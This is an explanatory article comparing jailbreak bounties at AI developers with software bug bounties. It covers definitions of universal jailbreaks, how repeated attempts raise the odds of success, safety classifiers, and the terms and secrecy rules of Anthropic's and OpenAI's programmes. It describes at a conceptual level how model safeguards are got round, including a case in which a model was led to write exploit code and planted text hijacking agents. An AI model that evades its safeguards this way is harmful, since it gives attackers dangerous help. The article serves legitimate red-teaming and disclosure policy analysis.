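# Bug bounties for AI jailbreaks compared with software bug bounties

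## What a bug bounty pays for, and how a jailbreak differs from a software flaw

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report specified kinds of flaws under set rules. In software, the flaw is a vulnerability, a defect in code or configuration that lets someone do what the system should prevent, such as reading another customer's files or running a program on a stranger's computer. Some developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make a similar offer for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to produce what its safeguards should block.

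### Where bounties came from

Netscape, maker of an early and widely used web browser, announced its "Bugs Bounty" in October 1995. According to Newsbytes' *Netscape Offers Rewards To "Bug Catchers"* (1995), the first person to report a severe security bug in the test version of Navigator 2.0 would receive $1,000, and reporters of lesser security bugs would receive company merchandise.

People argued about Netscape's motives within days. The company's marketing chief told Newsbytes that he wanted an "extensive, open review" of the product. But according to the book chapter *Implementation Flaws*, newspapers had put the browser's security bugs on their front pages that year, and public confidence had suffered. On the cypherpunks mailing list, used by cryptographers and privacy activists, the Netscape employee Jeff Weinstein called the bounty an experiment and admitted, "We have no idea how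 valuable it will be." An anonymous poster replied in *Re: Netscape rewards are an insult* (1995) that the scheme was a sham, thrown together as public relations after outsiders had cracked the browser's protection for credit-card data. The charge is weak evidence about Netscape, because the poster was aggrieved that the company had left an e-mail unanswered for almost a week. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who heads the non-profit FAR.AI, make a similar but milder criticism of today's jailbreak bounties. They argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) that the bounties' secrecy terms do more for developers' reputations than for public safety.

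Few companies copied Netscape at first. According to Decipher's *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money*, bug bounties took off nine years later, when Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, began paying $500 for critical bugs. Google offered up to $1,337 in 2010, and Mozilla responded by offering $3,000, according to Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs—and money*. In the 2010s, platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd began running programmes for client companies and connecting them with researchers. Ellis and Stevens, in *Bounty Everything*, find that these platforms now organise the vast majority of bounty work.

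### One report, from scope to disclosure

In 2025, a researcher reported a flaw in Google's Chrome browser involving the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. The report went through every step of a mature bug bounty programme.

A company publishes the scope of its bug bounty before accepting reports. The scope in Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* covers any code that has reached even a fraction of users, including components taken from other projects, but excludes code added within the previous 48 hours. Google also does not pay for flaws it receives through an exploit broker, a firm that buys working attacks and resells them, usually to governments, without telling the vendor.

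A researcher who goes by Micky submitted the report on 22 April. Google asks that reports include numbered steps, the affected version and a proof of concept (a small working demonstration). Micky's demonstration broke out of the sandbox and opened the calculator on the target machine, and he said it worked 70 to 80% of the time (Kovacs, in *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000*).

Next, staff triage incoming reports, checking them for validity, novelty and severity. Google considers only the first report that contains enough evidence to reproduce the problem. Later reports of the same flaw are duplicates and usually earn nothing. The rediscovery rate, the share of known flaws that a second party finds independently within a given time, matters a good deal to the economics of bounties. Platforms triage reports in much the same way. On HackerOne, *Report States* uses the label "triaged"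 for a flaw that is live and reproducible, and the *Post-Submission Guide* gives a provisional estimate of roughly two to four business days for that verdict.

A valid flaw then gets a severity rating. Many companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. An analyst works out the score by answering set questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account and how much data the attack exposes. The software company GitLab uses the score directly in calculating the bounty, according to its *HackerOne Process*. The score is less objective than it looks. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-4609* (2025) lists Micky's flaw at 9.6, which is "Critical" under CVSS, while Google rated it only "High" on its own scale.

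Google released the Chrome fix in mid-May, before deciding on the reward. The release notes, which Jolly (2025) copied into the Gentoo Linux bug tracker on 15 May, list the reward as "TBD" because Google considers payment only after it has fixed a bug. GitLab, by contrast, pays part of the reward at triage. Google eventually paid $250,000, its maximum for this type of flaw. It makes most reports public 14 weeks after the fix, and it has since published the details of this one.

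### What a jailbreak is

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets round the refusal. Many jailbreaks work for only one question or phrasing. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Developers worry about this kind most because someone building a weapon would need answers to many questions. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, pays for jailbreaks under the rules in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), which describes a universal jailbreak as a technique that works "regardless of the input prompt". In practice, Anthropic gives accepted participants a set of harmful biological questions and judges a method by the answers it extracts.

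Besides training a model to refuse, developers can add a safety classifier, a separate automated system that screens the model's inputs, outputs or internal states and blocks harmful exchanges. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company builds its classifiers from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. A Claude model uses the list to generate many artificial conversations, some in the style of known jailbreaks. The classifier learns from these to allow, for example, a recipe for mustard but block one for mustard gas. An attacker then has to get past both the classifier and the model's own training.

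A jailbreak can also be a probabilistic failure, meaning that the same prompt works on some attempts and not on others. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the system normally picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it in full on the next. If a prompt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 5%, someone who tries the prompt five times has a 23% chance of seeing it work at least once, and someone who tries it fifty times has a 92% chance. An employee who tries a reported prompt only a few times may well conclude that it doesn't work, even though a patient attacker could rely on it.

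### Five differences

A software flaw has a specific location in the code. In 2023 Jay Satiro reported one in curl, a free data-transfer program that many other applications contain. The project's advisory, *CVE-2023-38545* (2023), identifies the exact code change that introduced the flaw and the range of versions that contain it. Nobody can do this for a jailbreak, because a model's behaviour comes from its training data rather than from a line a programmer got wrong. For this reason *Securing AI*, a report by the Georgetown think tank CSET, describes the vulnerabilities of machine learning in general as harder to identify precisely yet sometimes easy to exploit. A developer can often tell which layer let a harmful answer through, but little more than that. This also makes bounty rules harder to apply. HackerOne lets a company mark two reports as duplicates when one fix resolves both, but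 without a shared line of code, deciding whether two jailbreaks are the same depends on someone's judgement of how similar they look.

HackerOne makes reproducibility a condition of payment. For jailbreak programmes, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) advise developers to make reports easy to track and replay, for example with unique identifiers (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*). Software exploits can be unreliable too. Micky's attack failed at least one time in five, and Google expects some demonstrations to run in a loop until the timing is right. But when a software exploit fails, an engineer can still find the mistake in the source code. A jailbreak has no equivalent code to inspect, so the evidence has to be a count of attempts and successes.

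A software fix is usually easier to check than a jailbreak fix. Satiro's flaw arose because curl mishandled overlong host names during a slow connection. *How I made a heap overflow in curl* (2023) reports that curl has returned an error instead since version 8.4.0, and that the developers added a test for this case, which anyone can rerun on later versions. Software analysis can still miss things. After the advisory came out, another researcher showed that a larger memory buffer, which the curl team had thought sufficient protection, left a lesser attack open. For a jailbreak, replaying the reported prompt shows only that this wording no longer works, and a slight variation may, so developers measure success rates over many prompts. Anthropic ran 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts against one of its models and found that 86% succeeded without classifiers and 4.4%, or about 440, succeeded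 with them. Unlike curl's fix, the classifiers also had drawbacks. They raised computing costs by 23.7%, and an earlier, stricter prototype refused too many harmless questions.

A jailbreak yields text, and how much harm the text adds depends on whether the reader could have found it elsewhere, such as in a textbook or from a model with weaker safeguards. An attacker who escapes Chrome's sandbox, by contrast, controls somebody's computer regardless of what information is public. Anthropic therefore pays for jailbreaks on a sliding scale according to how detailed and accurate the answers are, but this doesn't fully account for what is already available. In a public test in February 2025, Anthropic graded answers automatically by comparing them with what one of its own models produced without safeguards. That comparison measures how much the safeguards were holding back from the user, not how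 much the answer adds to public knowledge.

AI developers can usually deploy a repair more easily than software vendors can. The fix to curl's code protected nobody until people upgraded, and according to the advisory, many applications contain curl without advertising it. Chrome's flaw also required updates to Edge, Opera, Brave and other browsers built on the same code (Cimpanu, *Researcher scores $250,000 for Chrome bug*, 2025). By contrast, most people reach an AI developer's models over the internet, so a new classifier on the company's servers covers all of them at once. For hosted chatbots, responsibility for repairs has shifted from users to vendors, the opposite of what CSET expected as machine learning spread. However, a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, and one company's new classifier does not protect a rival whose model is vulnerable to the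 same method. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs".

The last difference also weakens a traditional reason for publishing flaws. curl's users needed the advisory to protect themselves, but a chatbot's users have nothing to install. Anthropic forbids participants from revealing jailbreaks, even resolved ones, without its consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that this prevents other developers and governments from learning what went wrong. They want researchers to be free to publish an outline of a jailbreak once the developer has had time to fix it.

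### What the developer gets

In the Chrome case, Google learned of a defect it had not known about, in a component it could name, and removed it. A developer that pays for a jailbreak gets at least a method that worked at some rate, against one version of the safeguards, on one list of questions. Besides finding universal jailbreaks, Anthropic says it wants to continuously assess how well its safeguards work, test whether its monitoring detects attacks, and provide a central, legitimate channel for reports. An assessment could have value even if nobody finds a qualifying flaw and the company pays out nothing. The NCSC and AISI broadly welcome these programmes but caution that having one does not in itself make a model safer. They also say that how to mitigate the weaknesses outsiders report still needs research.

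## The jailbreak bounties AI developers have offered since 2023

### OpenAI and Google leave jailbreaks out

OpenAI opened its first bug bounty on 11 April 2023, offering $200 to $20,000 for security flaws reported through Bugcrowd but nothing for jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2023). According to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, the rules at launch excluded "issues related to the content of model prompts and responses" unless they also had a security impact that OpenAI could verify directly. On Bugcrowd, OpenAI's examples of what it would not pay for included jailbreaks, getting the model to explain how to do bad things, and getting it to write malicious code. It put this passage between two warnings in capital letters to stop and not skim, presumably because it expected people to send jailbreaks anyway.

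OpenAI's reason for not paying for jailbreaks was that model safety problems are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often take substantial research to address. If no single change gets rid of a jailbreak, the company could keep paying for variations on the same weakness without ever fixing it. OpenAI evidently still thought the reports were useful, since it asked people to submit them through an unpaid feedback form so that its researchers could use them to improve the model.

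Google also excluded jailbreaks from its bounties. When it extended its reward programme to generative AI in October 2023, it ruled out rewards for getting a harmful answer that is already available online (Google, 2023). A year later, Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks altogether. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who typed it, so its impact on users is hard for staff to assess. Duplicates are hard to identify. A model may also have infinitely many possible jailbreaks, in which case removing them all may be infeasible.

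The point about sessions matters little for the dangers developers now worry about most. If someone extracts instructions for a weapon, the people at risk may never have used the chatbot, so it makes no difference whose session the answer appeared in. Duplicates and the endless supply of jailbreaks are harder to dismiss, and anyone designing a jailbreak bounty has to deal with both.

Google acknowledged that bug hunters kept asking it to include jailbreaks. It planned to give selected researchers grants to study them, partly to find objective ways of classifying their impact and recognising duplicates. In October 2025 it launched a separate AI reward programme with rewards of up to $20,000. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, this again excluded jailbreaks, as well as prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in text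 the model will read. Getting the model to produce forbidden content therefore still earns nothing. Google does pay if an injected instruction makes one of its products take a harmful action or leak someone's data, according to a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*.

### Anthropic pays for universal jailbreaks

Before August 2024, Anthropic ran an invitation-only bounty on HackerOne for safety problems in its released models. In *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, published that month, it offered up to $15,000 for a novel universal jailbreak in high-risk subjects such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions.

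This definition avoids much of the difficulty that OpenAI and Google had described. Because Anthropic chose the questions, it didn't have to work out from scratch why each answer was harmful, and it could ignore the many tricks that work on only one question. It still had to decide which methods were novel. Fixing jailbreaks was also less of a problem than in a finished product, because participants attacked a safeguard system that Anthropic had not yet released and could still change.

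Anthropic wanted applicants with experience in AI security or a record of finding jailbreaks. Applications closed on 16 August, and the company said it would contact successful applicants in the autumn. It expected the small first phase to help it refine its processes and give participants prompt feedback, and it planned to open the programme more widely later.

In February 2025, Anthropic ran an eight-level public test of its new classifiers. After the test had begun, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak, according to its *Constitutional Classifiers* post. None of Anthropic's other jailbreak offers with a stated reward has been open to everyone.

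In May, Anthropic (2025) returned to an invitation-only programme, offering up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak. Participants attacked an updated, unreleased version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and this time only jailbreaks on CBRN subjects counted. The company was preparing to meet the deployment standard for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter protections that its policy requires for sufficiently capable models. The programme ended on 18 May, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new one covering Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media and other public platforms. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, Anthropic used the form for these reports to promise successful submitters a reply within seven days, but did not explicitly offer money.

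Anthropic now runs a standing programme that pays up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak. The rules it published in March 2026 cover only biological threats. Participants get free access to a test version of the company's most advanced public model, protected by the same classifiers. They sign a non-disclosure agreement and may tell others only that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to reveal anything else, including the test questions, details of the classifiers and the names of other participants. Anthropic may use, share and publish whatever they submit, indefinitely and without further obligation to them.

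Over two years, Anthropic more than doubled its maximum reward and narrowed the subject from CBRN and cybersecurity to biology alone. Much of the narrowing is probably due to the classifiers, since a bounty on subjects they don't cover would reveal little about them.

### A separate channel for cyber jailbreaks

Cybersecurity became a focus again in the summer of 2026, after a jailbreak had led Anthropic to withdraw a model. Amazon researchers had bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak had exposed no unusual capability, because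 several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, although it named the models it had tested.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The same day, Anthropic announced that security researchers would be able to submit potential cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through a new HackerOne programme, which it later confirmed had launched. Neither announcement mentions a reward, an entry test or a confidentiality rule. Unless Anthropic pays under terms it has not announced, the programme is a reporting channel, not a bounty.

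Anthropic has been more specific about how it would grade the reports. Its draft scale runs from 0 to 4 and combines scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it

A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new rates 0, however high it scores on the other criteria. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to discover Log4Shell when no other tool could, it would have rated as severe. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

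Anthropic developed the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released the first version of a framework for the same purpose, according to Kumari's *AI jailbreak*. A shared jailbreak scale could help developers set rewards, as CVSS does in software, but adopting it doesn't commit a company to paying anyone.

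### OpenAI pays for jailbreaks in biology

OpenAI first offered money for jailbreaks in July 2025, two years after ruling them out, through a separate private programme. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to ten questions about biological and chemical dangers from ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. All ten answers had to come from a single prompt that worked in a new conversation. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would receive $10,000. OpenAI invited people from a list of trusted biology red-teamers (specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses), and others could apply with a short account of their record and a 150-word plan. A non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

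OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) followed in September with the same rewards, but it also required that the winning prompt not trigger the company's moderation. The following April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the list to five questions, limited the offer to GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex, the company's coding tool, and dropped the $10,000 prize for using several prompts.

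Requiring one prompt to get answers to every question makes a win easy to check, but it doesn't quite match the danger, because someone trying to make a weapon wouldn't mind using a different prompt for each question. In 2025 OpenAI offered $10,000 for getting every question answered that way. Under the GPT-5.5 terms, a researcher who did so could receive only a smaller, discretionary award for a partial win.

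OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 bounty into an ongoing private programme on 9 July and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. The higher reward applied to both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 until testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July. The programme now covers OpenAI's frontier models from GPT-5.6 onwards. Researchers can apply at any time and must still sign a non-disclosure agreement.

OpenAI's public programmes still exclude jailbreaks, even the Safety Bug Bounty, which it created for safety problems. OpenAI (2026) announced the launch of that programme on 25 March 2026. Infosecurity Magazine gives the date as 26 March 2026, and the Effective Altruism Forum post gives July 2025. The post may have confused the programme with the ChatGPT agent bounty, which dates from that month.

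The Safety Bug Bounty mainly covers AI agents that act for their users. For example, a researcher can claim a reward for showing that planted text hijacks another person's agent, if the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI may also reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm if they come with "actionable, discrete remediation steps", a requirement that reflects the objection from 2023. For jailbreaks, OpenAI refers researchers to its private campaigns.

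### The terms compared

The table covers Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes aimed specifically at jailbreaks. A dash means the company did not state the term in its announcement, and NDA stands for non-disclosure agreement.

| Date | Developer | Model or system | What counts as a win | Top reward | Who may enter | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic | Unreleased safeguards | Answers to a set number of harmful questions, including CBRN and cyber | $15,000 | Applicants by invitation | — |
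| February 2025 | Anthropic | Claude with new classifiers | All eight levels with a universal jailbreak | $20,000 | Anyone | — |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with unreleased classifiers | Verified universal jailbreak on CBRN subjects | $25,000 | Applicants by invitation | — |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | One prompt that answers ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 | Vetted applicants and invitees | NDA |
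| September 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | The same, without triggering moderation | $25,000 | Vetted applicants and invitees | NDA |
| Standing (rules of March 2026) | Anthropic | Latest model with classifiers | Novel method that gets detailed answers to preset biology questions | $35,000 | Accepted applicants | NDA |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | One prompt that answers five biology questions, without triggering moderation | $25,000, then $50,000 from July | Vetted applicants and invitees | NDA |
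| July 2026, ongoing | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 and later models | Universal jailbreak that defeats a preset biology challenge | $50,000 | Accepted applicants | NDA |
| July 2026, ongoing | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | Cyber jailbreak, with a draft severity scale | — | — | — |

### Other developers and outside buyers

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, compared seven companies and found no bounty for universal jailbreaks at xAI or at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. Meta paid only for privacy and security problems, such as attacks that extract a model's training data. These findings are more than a year old, and such surveys can go out of date quickly. For example, the institute found that OpenAI offered only unpaid early access to safety researchers, but OpenAI announced its ChatGPT agent bounty that same month.

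Researchers can also sell jailbreaks to 0DIN, a bounty programme created by Mozilla that buys flaws in other companies' widely used models. In July 2025, it covered both commercial and open-source models, including those from OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic. If a report is valid, 0DIN may offer to buy it. According to CyberMaterial, 0DIN contacts the affected vendor after a sale, unlike an exploit broker.

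0DIN's prices are far below the developers'. In June 2026, its *Program Scope* listed $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak of a model's guardrails and a top price of $15,000 for extracting a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The prices aren't directly comparable, because 0DIN pays for getting past a model's guardrails, which is a lower bar than getting the model to answer every question on a developer's list.

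Contests also offer money for jailbreaks. In October 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan relaunched its public arena with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from leading AI companies (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

### Narrow questions, vetted entrants and secrecy

Most of the developers' offers cover a narrow subject, usually biology, and a fixed list of questions. The developer typically chooses who may take part, requires participants to keep the results confidential and keeps some discretion over payment. Each of these terms has a practical justification, but together they leave outsiders with little information.

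The fixed list lets the developer tell a win from a near miss and avoid arguments about how harmful a given answer is. But it leaves out a great deal, so someone who finds a reliable way to make Claude help with fraud has no claim under the standing programme. In the May 2026 rules of its public security bounty, Anthropic asks people who find jailbreaks to report them by e-mail and does not mention payment. The Effective Altruism Forum post argues that every developer should at least pay for evidence that a model gives substantial help with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks, even if the method works only once.

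Anthropic said in both 2024 and 2025 that it vetted participants because a small group lets it answer submissions quickly. Caution about strangers trying to extract weapons information would be another good reason. But Anthropic opened its February 2025 test to the public, so a developer can evidently run an open challenge, at least for a short time. The forum post suggests a compromise in which newcomers first prove themselves in a test environment, with a language model helping to grade their attempts.

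The secrecy rules are the hardest to justify, partly because the same companies give software researchers more freedom to disclose what they find. In its security bounty, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities once they have agreed the timing with the company, and promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. But its rule against revealing jailbreaks without consent, read literally, would prevent participants in its jailbreak programme from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness. Google's stated principle for its own AI bounties is "we buy bugs, not silence", although those bounties don't cover jailbreaks.

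Developers have reasons to keep some details secret. Anyone who knew the test questions could tailor a method to them, and a working jailbreak for biological weapons is dangerous to publish. Even a blocked jailbreak may help an attacker find a variation that still works. This danger is a reason to withhold the exact prompt, but a weaker reason to withhold the fact that someone found a jailbreak, or the kind of outline that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want researchers to be free to publish.

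Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, objected to secrecy when OpenAI launched its first bounty in 2023. She told TechTarget that the best researchers refuse to sign non-disclosure agreements "in exchange for pay that isn't guaranteed at all", and that the public should hear about risks the company chooses not to fix. TechTarget reported that the programme forbade publication, but under its rules on Bugcrowd, OpenAI aimed to authorise publication within 90 days of a report. OpenAI set no such target in its announcements of the biology bounties. Moussouris's objection therefore applies more strongly to jailbreaks, which OpenAI says may have no direct fix.

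Companies have discretion over payment for both software bugs and jailbreaks. OpenAI reserves the right to change the priority and reward of a software report, but it promises a detailed explanation when it lowers a rating. For jailbreaks, it has published no criteria for a partial win, and Anthropic decides what counts as a substantial amount of harmful information by its "sole criteria and discretion". Participants who think they were underpaid can't publish their jailbreak to make their case, and other researchers can't look up what earlier winners received for similar work.

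The maximum reward has nevertheless risen from $15,000 in 2024 to $50,000 in 2026. Rewards for software flaws have also risen. In November 2026, OpenAI increased its maximum for an exceptional security flaw to $172,000, including bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

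## Three views of what the money buys: robustness, reassurance or measurement

A company that offers $50,000 for a jailbreak could be buying robustness, reassurance or a measurement. It is buying robustness if outsiders' reports help it repair its safeguards and make the model harder to misuse. It is buying reassurance if the main effect is that customers and regulators worry less. It is buying a measurement if the offer reveals how hard the safeguards are to break.

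One programme can provide robustness, reassurance and measurement, but the difference matters when judging whether the money was well spent. If nobody finds a qualifying jailbreak, the developer has no report to learn from and the model is no more robust than before, but the company can publicise the result as reassurance. Whether the result also measures robustness depends on who tried and how hard. If participants find ten jailbreaks and the company fixes them all, the model is probably safer, but the publicity is less reassuring and the measurement describes safeguards that the company has since replaced.

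### Robustness: outsiders' reports make the model harder to misuse

The proposal to pay for AI safety problems is older than ChatGPT. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, recommended that developers try "bias and safety bounties" because outsiders had "too little incentive, and no formal process" for finding and reporting problems. Twitter offered bounties the next year for biases in the algorithm that cropped its users' pictures, according to *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021). Patrick Levermore worked the proposal out in more detail in a 2023 report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, after interviewing people at OpenAI, Anthropic and HackerOne, among others. Together with what developers themselves have said, their case comes to this:

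1. However carefully a developer tests its model, its staff will miss some jailbreaks that outsiders can find.
2. A reward gives outsiders a reason to look for these jailbreaks and to tell the developer before anyone uses them to cause harm.
3. The developer can turn a report into a repair that also stops similar attacks.
4. Each repair of this kind makes the next successful jailbreak more expensive to find.
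5. Paying for jailbreaks therefore makes the model harder to misuse.

Levermore gives two reasons why outsiders find what insiders miss. A large and varied group will try things that a small team of colleagues won't. Salaried testers may also have a conflict of interest, since they are judging their employer's product and sometimes their colleagues' work. He cites a case from Google's Chrome browser in which one contestant's attack prompted a full review of a component, and the review uncovered several more vulnerabilities. HackerOne, which ran Anthropic's public test in February 2025, makes a similar claim in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, where a staff member praises its researchers' habit of "finding flaws others might miss". The company sells access to those researchers, so this is partly an advertisement.

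The second premise concerns what happens to a flaw after someone finds it. Without a bounty, as Brundage and colleagues point out, the finder can publish the flaw or sell it. Alex Rice, HackerOne's chief technology officer, told Levermore that well-resourced people with bad intentions will find dangerous methods anyway, so a bounty only improves the chance that well-intentioned people find them first. Anthropic likewise says it wants to find and fix major jailbreaks before malicious actors can use them. But Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at ARC Evals, which tested models for dangerous abilities, worried that people hunting for dangerous outputs might share techniques that others could use. Someone who holds the robustness view can therefore defend the secrecy that critics object to.

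A bounty report describing a new jailbreak method can give Anthropic another style of attack to imitate when it trains its classifiers. The company did something similar after Amazon's researchers, working outside a bounty, got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. It trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour they had described, and says this now blocks their technique in over 99% of cases, although it also blocks more harmless coding requests.

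What Anthropic calls a safety margin illustrates how a developer can make attacks harder. The company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless but lie close to harmful ones. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier therefore reaches only borderline material, and has to push a good deal further to get anything dangerous. Widening the margin increases that distance but also means refusing more legitimate users. Anthropic says its classifiers make successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce", but that making any model fully robust is probably impossible. This concession makes the robustness view more plausible, because a developer only has to make jailbreaks hard enough that most attackers give up or look elsewhere.

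The weakest step is probably turning reports into fixes, and even people who hold this view have doubts about it. Levermore expected safety bounties to succeed less than software bounties because AI developers find it harder to fix problems quickly, and Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. Levermore also thought that a single submission would rarely improve a system's safety. He saw more value in collecting many reports, which could help a developer identify common kinds of attack and defend against each kind as a whole. But one researcher told him that OpenAI's small 2022 contest for feedback on ChatGPT had produced more examples of known problems and no valuable new insight. The researcher blamed this mainly on how OpenAI had set up the contest.

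One version of the robustness view depends less on repairs. According to Levermore, bounties teach people to test AI systems and help employers spot the good testers, who may later work for auditors or for developers' own testing teams. On this view, the people a bounty attracts make the model safer even if their first reports were of little use. This benefit would be hard to see in any programme's results, and a developer could also get it by hiring and training testers directly.

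None of these advocates thinks a bounty is enough. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* says that bounties "do not shift the burden from AI developers", who should also put more resources into finding problems before release.

### Reassurance: the programme works as publicity

Katie Moussouris, who helped create Microsoft's bounty programme and objected to the secrecy of OpenAI's first bounty, has spent years criticising how other companies use theirs. She calls the problem "bug bounty Botox". At the Black Hat security conference in 2022, she described organisations that "check a box saying they have a program" and use non-disclosure terms to keep the bugs secret. She said "they might pay for them, but they're not fixing them" (Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA*). In the abstract of a talk, *Bug bounty botox*, Moussouris (2019) called some programmes "superficial security performance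 art".

She was talking about software, but the argument carries over to jailbreak bounties:

1. The developer chooses the model, the harms that count, the participants and the judges.
2. The developer also decides how much outsiders learn about the reports and about what it did with them.
3. A company that repairs almost nothing can therefore announce the same bounty, in the same words, as a company that repairs everything.
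4. So the existence of a bounty tells regulators and customers very little about how safe the model is.
5. If the announcement makes them less worried anyway, the developer has bought reassurance that the evidence doesn't justify.

The argument holds even if developers act in good faith, because outsiders could not distinguish a conscientiously run programme from a cosmetic one.

The developer's role as judge has already caused a dispute outside any bounty. According to Kovacs, when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples and rejected the claim. It said that the model hadn't produced some of the outputs and that the others contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic may well have been right, but it was judging its own safeguards, as it does in its bounties.

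Secrecy also reduces the pressure on developers to fix jailbreaks. In software, researchers usually report a flaw privately and give the vendor time to repair it. Schneier on Security's *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2025) argues that this works "only as long as full disclosure is the threat". A vendor that does nothing knows that the researcher may eventually publish. A participant who has signed a non-disclosure agreement can't make that threat, so a developer that ignores a jailbreak faces no pressure from the person most likely to notice. Anthropic has promised to notify its contacts in the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. That would replace some of the pressure, although Anthropic would presumably have a large say in which jailbreaks are significant.

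Critics of software bounties had noticed the same thing by 2020, when the magazine CSO investigated the platforms that run them. CSO concluded that "silence is the commodity the market appears to be demanding," as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Bug Bounty Programs Are Being Used to Buy Silence*. Robert Graham, also quoted by Schneier on Security, said that the more companies impose non-disclosure agreements on bounties, "the more they become about marketing rather than security".

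A secret bounty could leave the public worse informed than no bounty, because people who would have posted a jailbreak online might submit it privately for money. Levermore counts this among the main risks. Akash Wasil, whom he consulted, argued that when users publicised the alarming behaviour of Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, they did very little harm and got policymakers interested in AI risk. Levermore answered that a bounty is still more likely than an audit to lead to publication, since an open contest attracts many people who have no contract or personal connection with the developer. This is a reasonable defence of open contests, but it doesn't apply to the closed programmes that Anthropic and OpenAI now run.

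Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) made this charge against AI red-teaming in general. For *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, they examined six exercises, five of them by AI companies, and read public comments sent to a US standards agency. They concluded that using red-teaming as an answer to every worry about safety "verges on security theater", and that the way people talk about it serves mainly "to assuage regulators and other concerned parties". Examples of the harmful behaviour testers found were public in only three of the six cases.

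This evidence bears only partly on bounties. The researchers found their six cases by searching for reports and news stories, so the cases can't represent everything companies do. Some of the secrecy was also justified, because one exercise concerned national security, and one of the three more open cases released nearly 39,000 attacks. Jailbreak bounties also avoid vagueness, the fault that Feffer and colleagues criticise most. Their announcements usually say which model participants will attack, which kinds of harm are in scope and what counts as success. Bounties do much worse on the questions that Feffer and colleagues want organisers to answer afterwards, such as who will see the reports, who is responsible for the repairs and how anyone will check that the repairs work.

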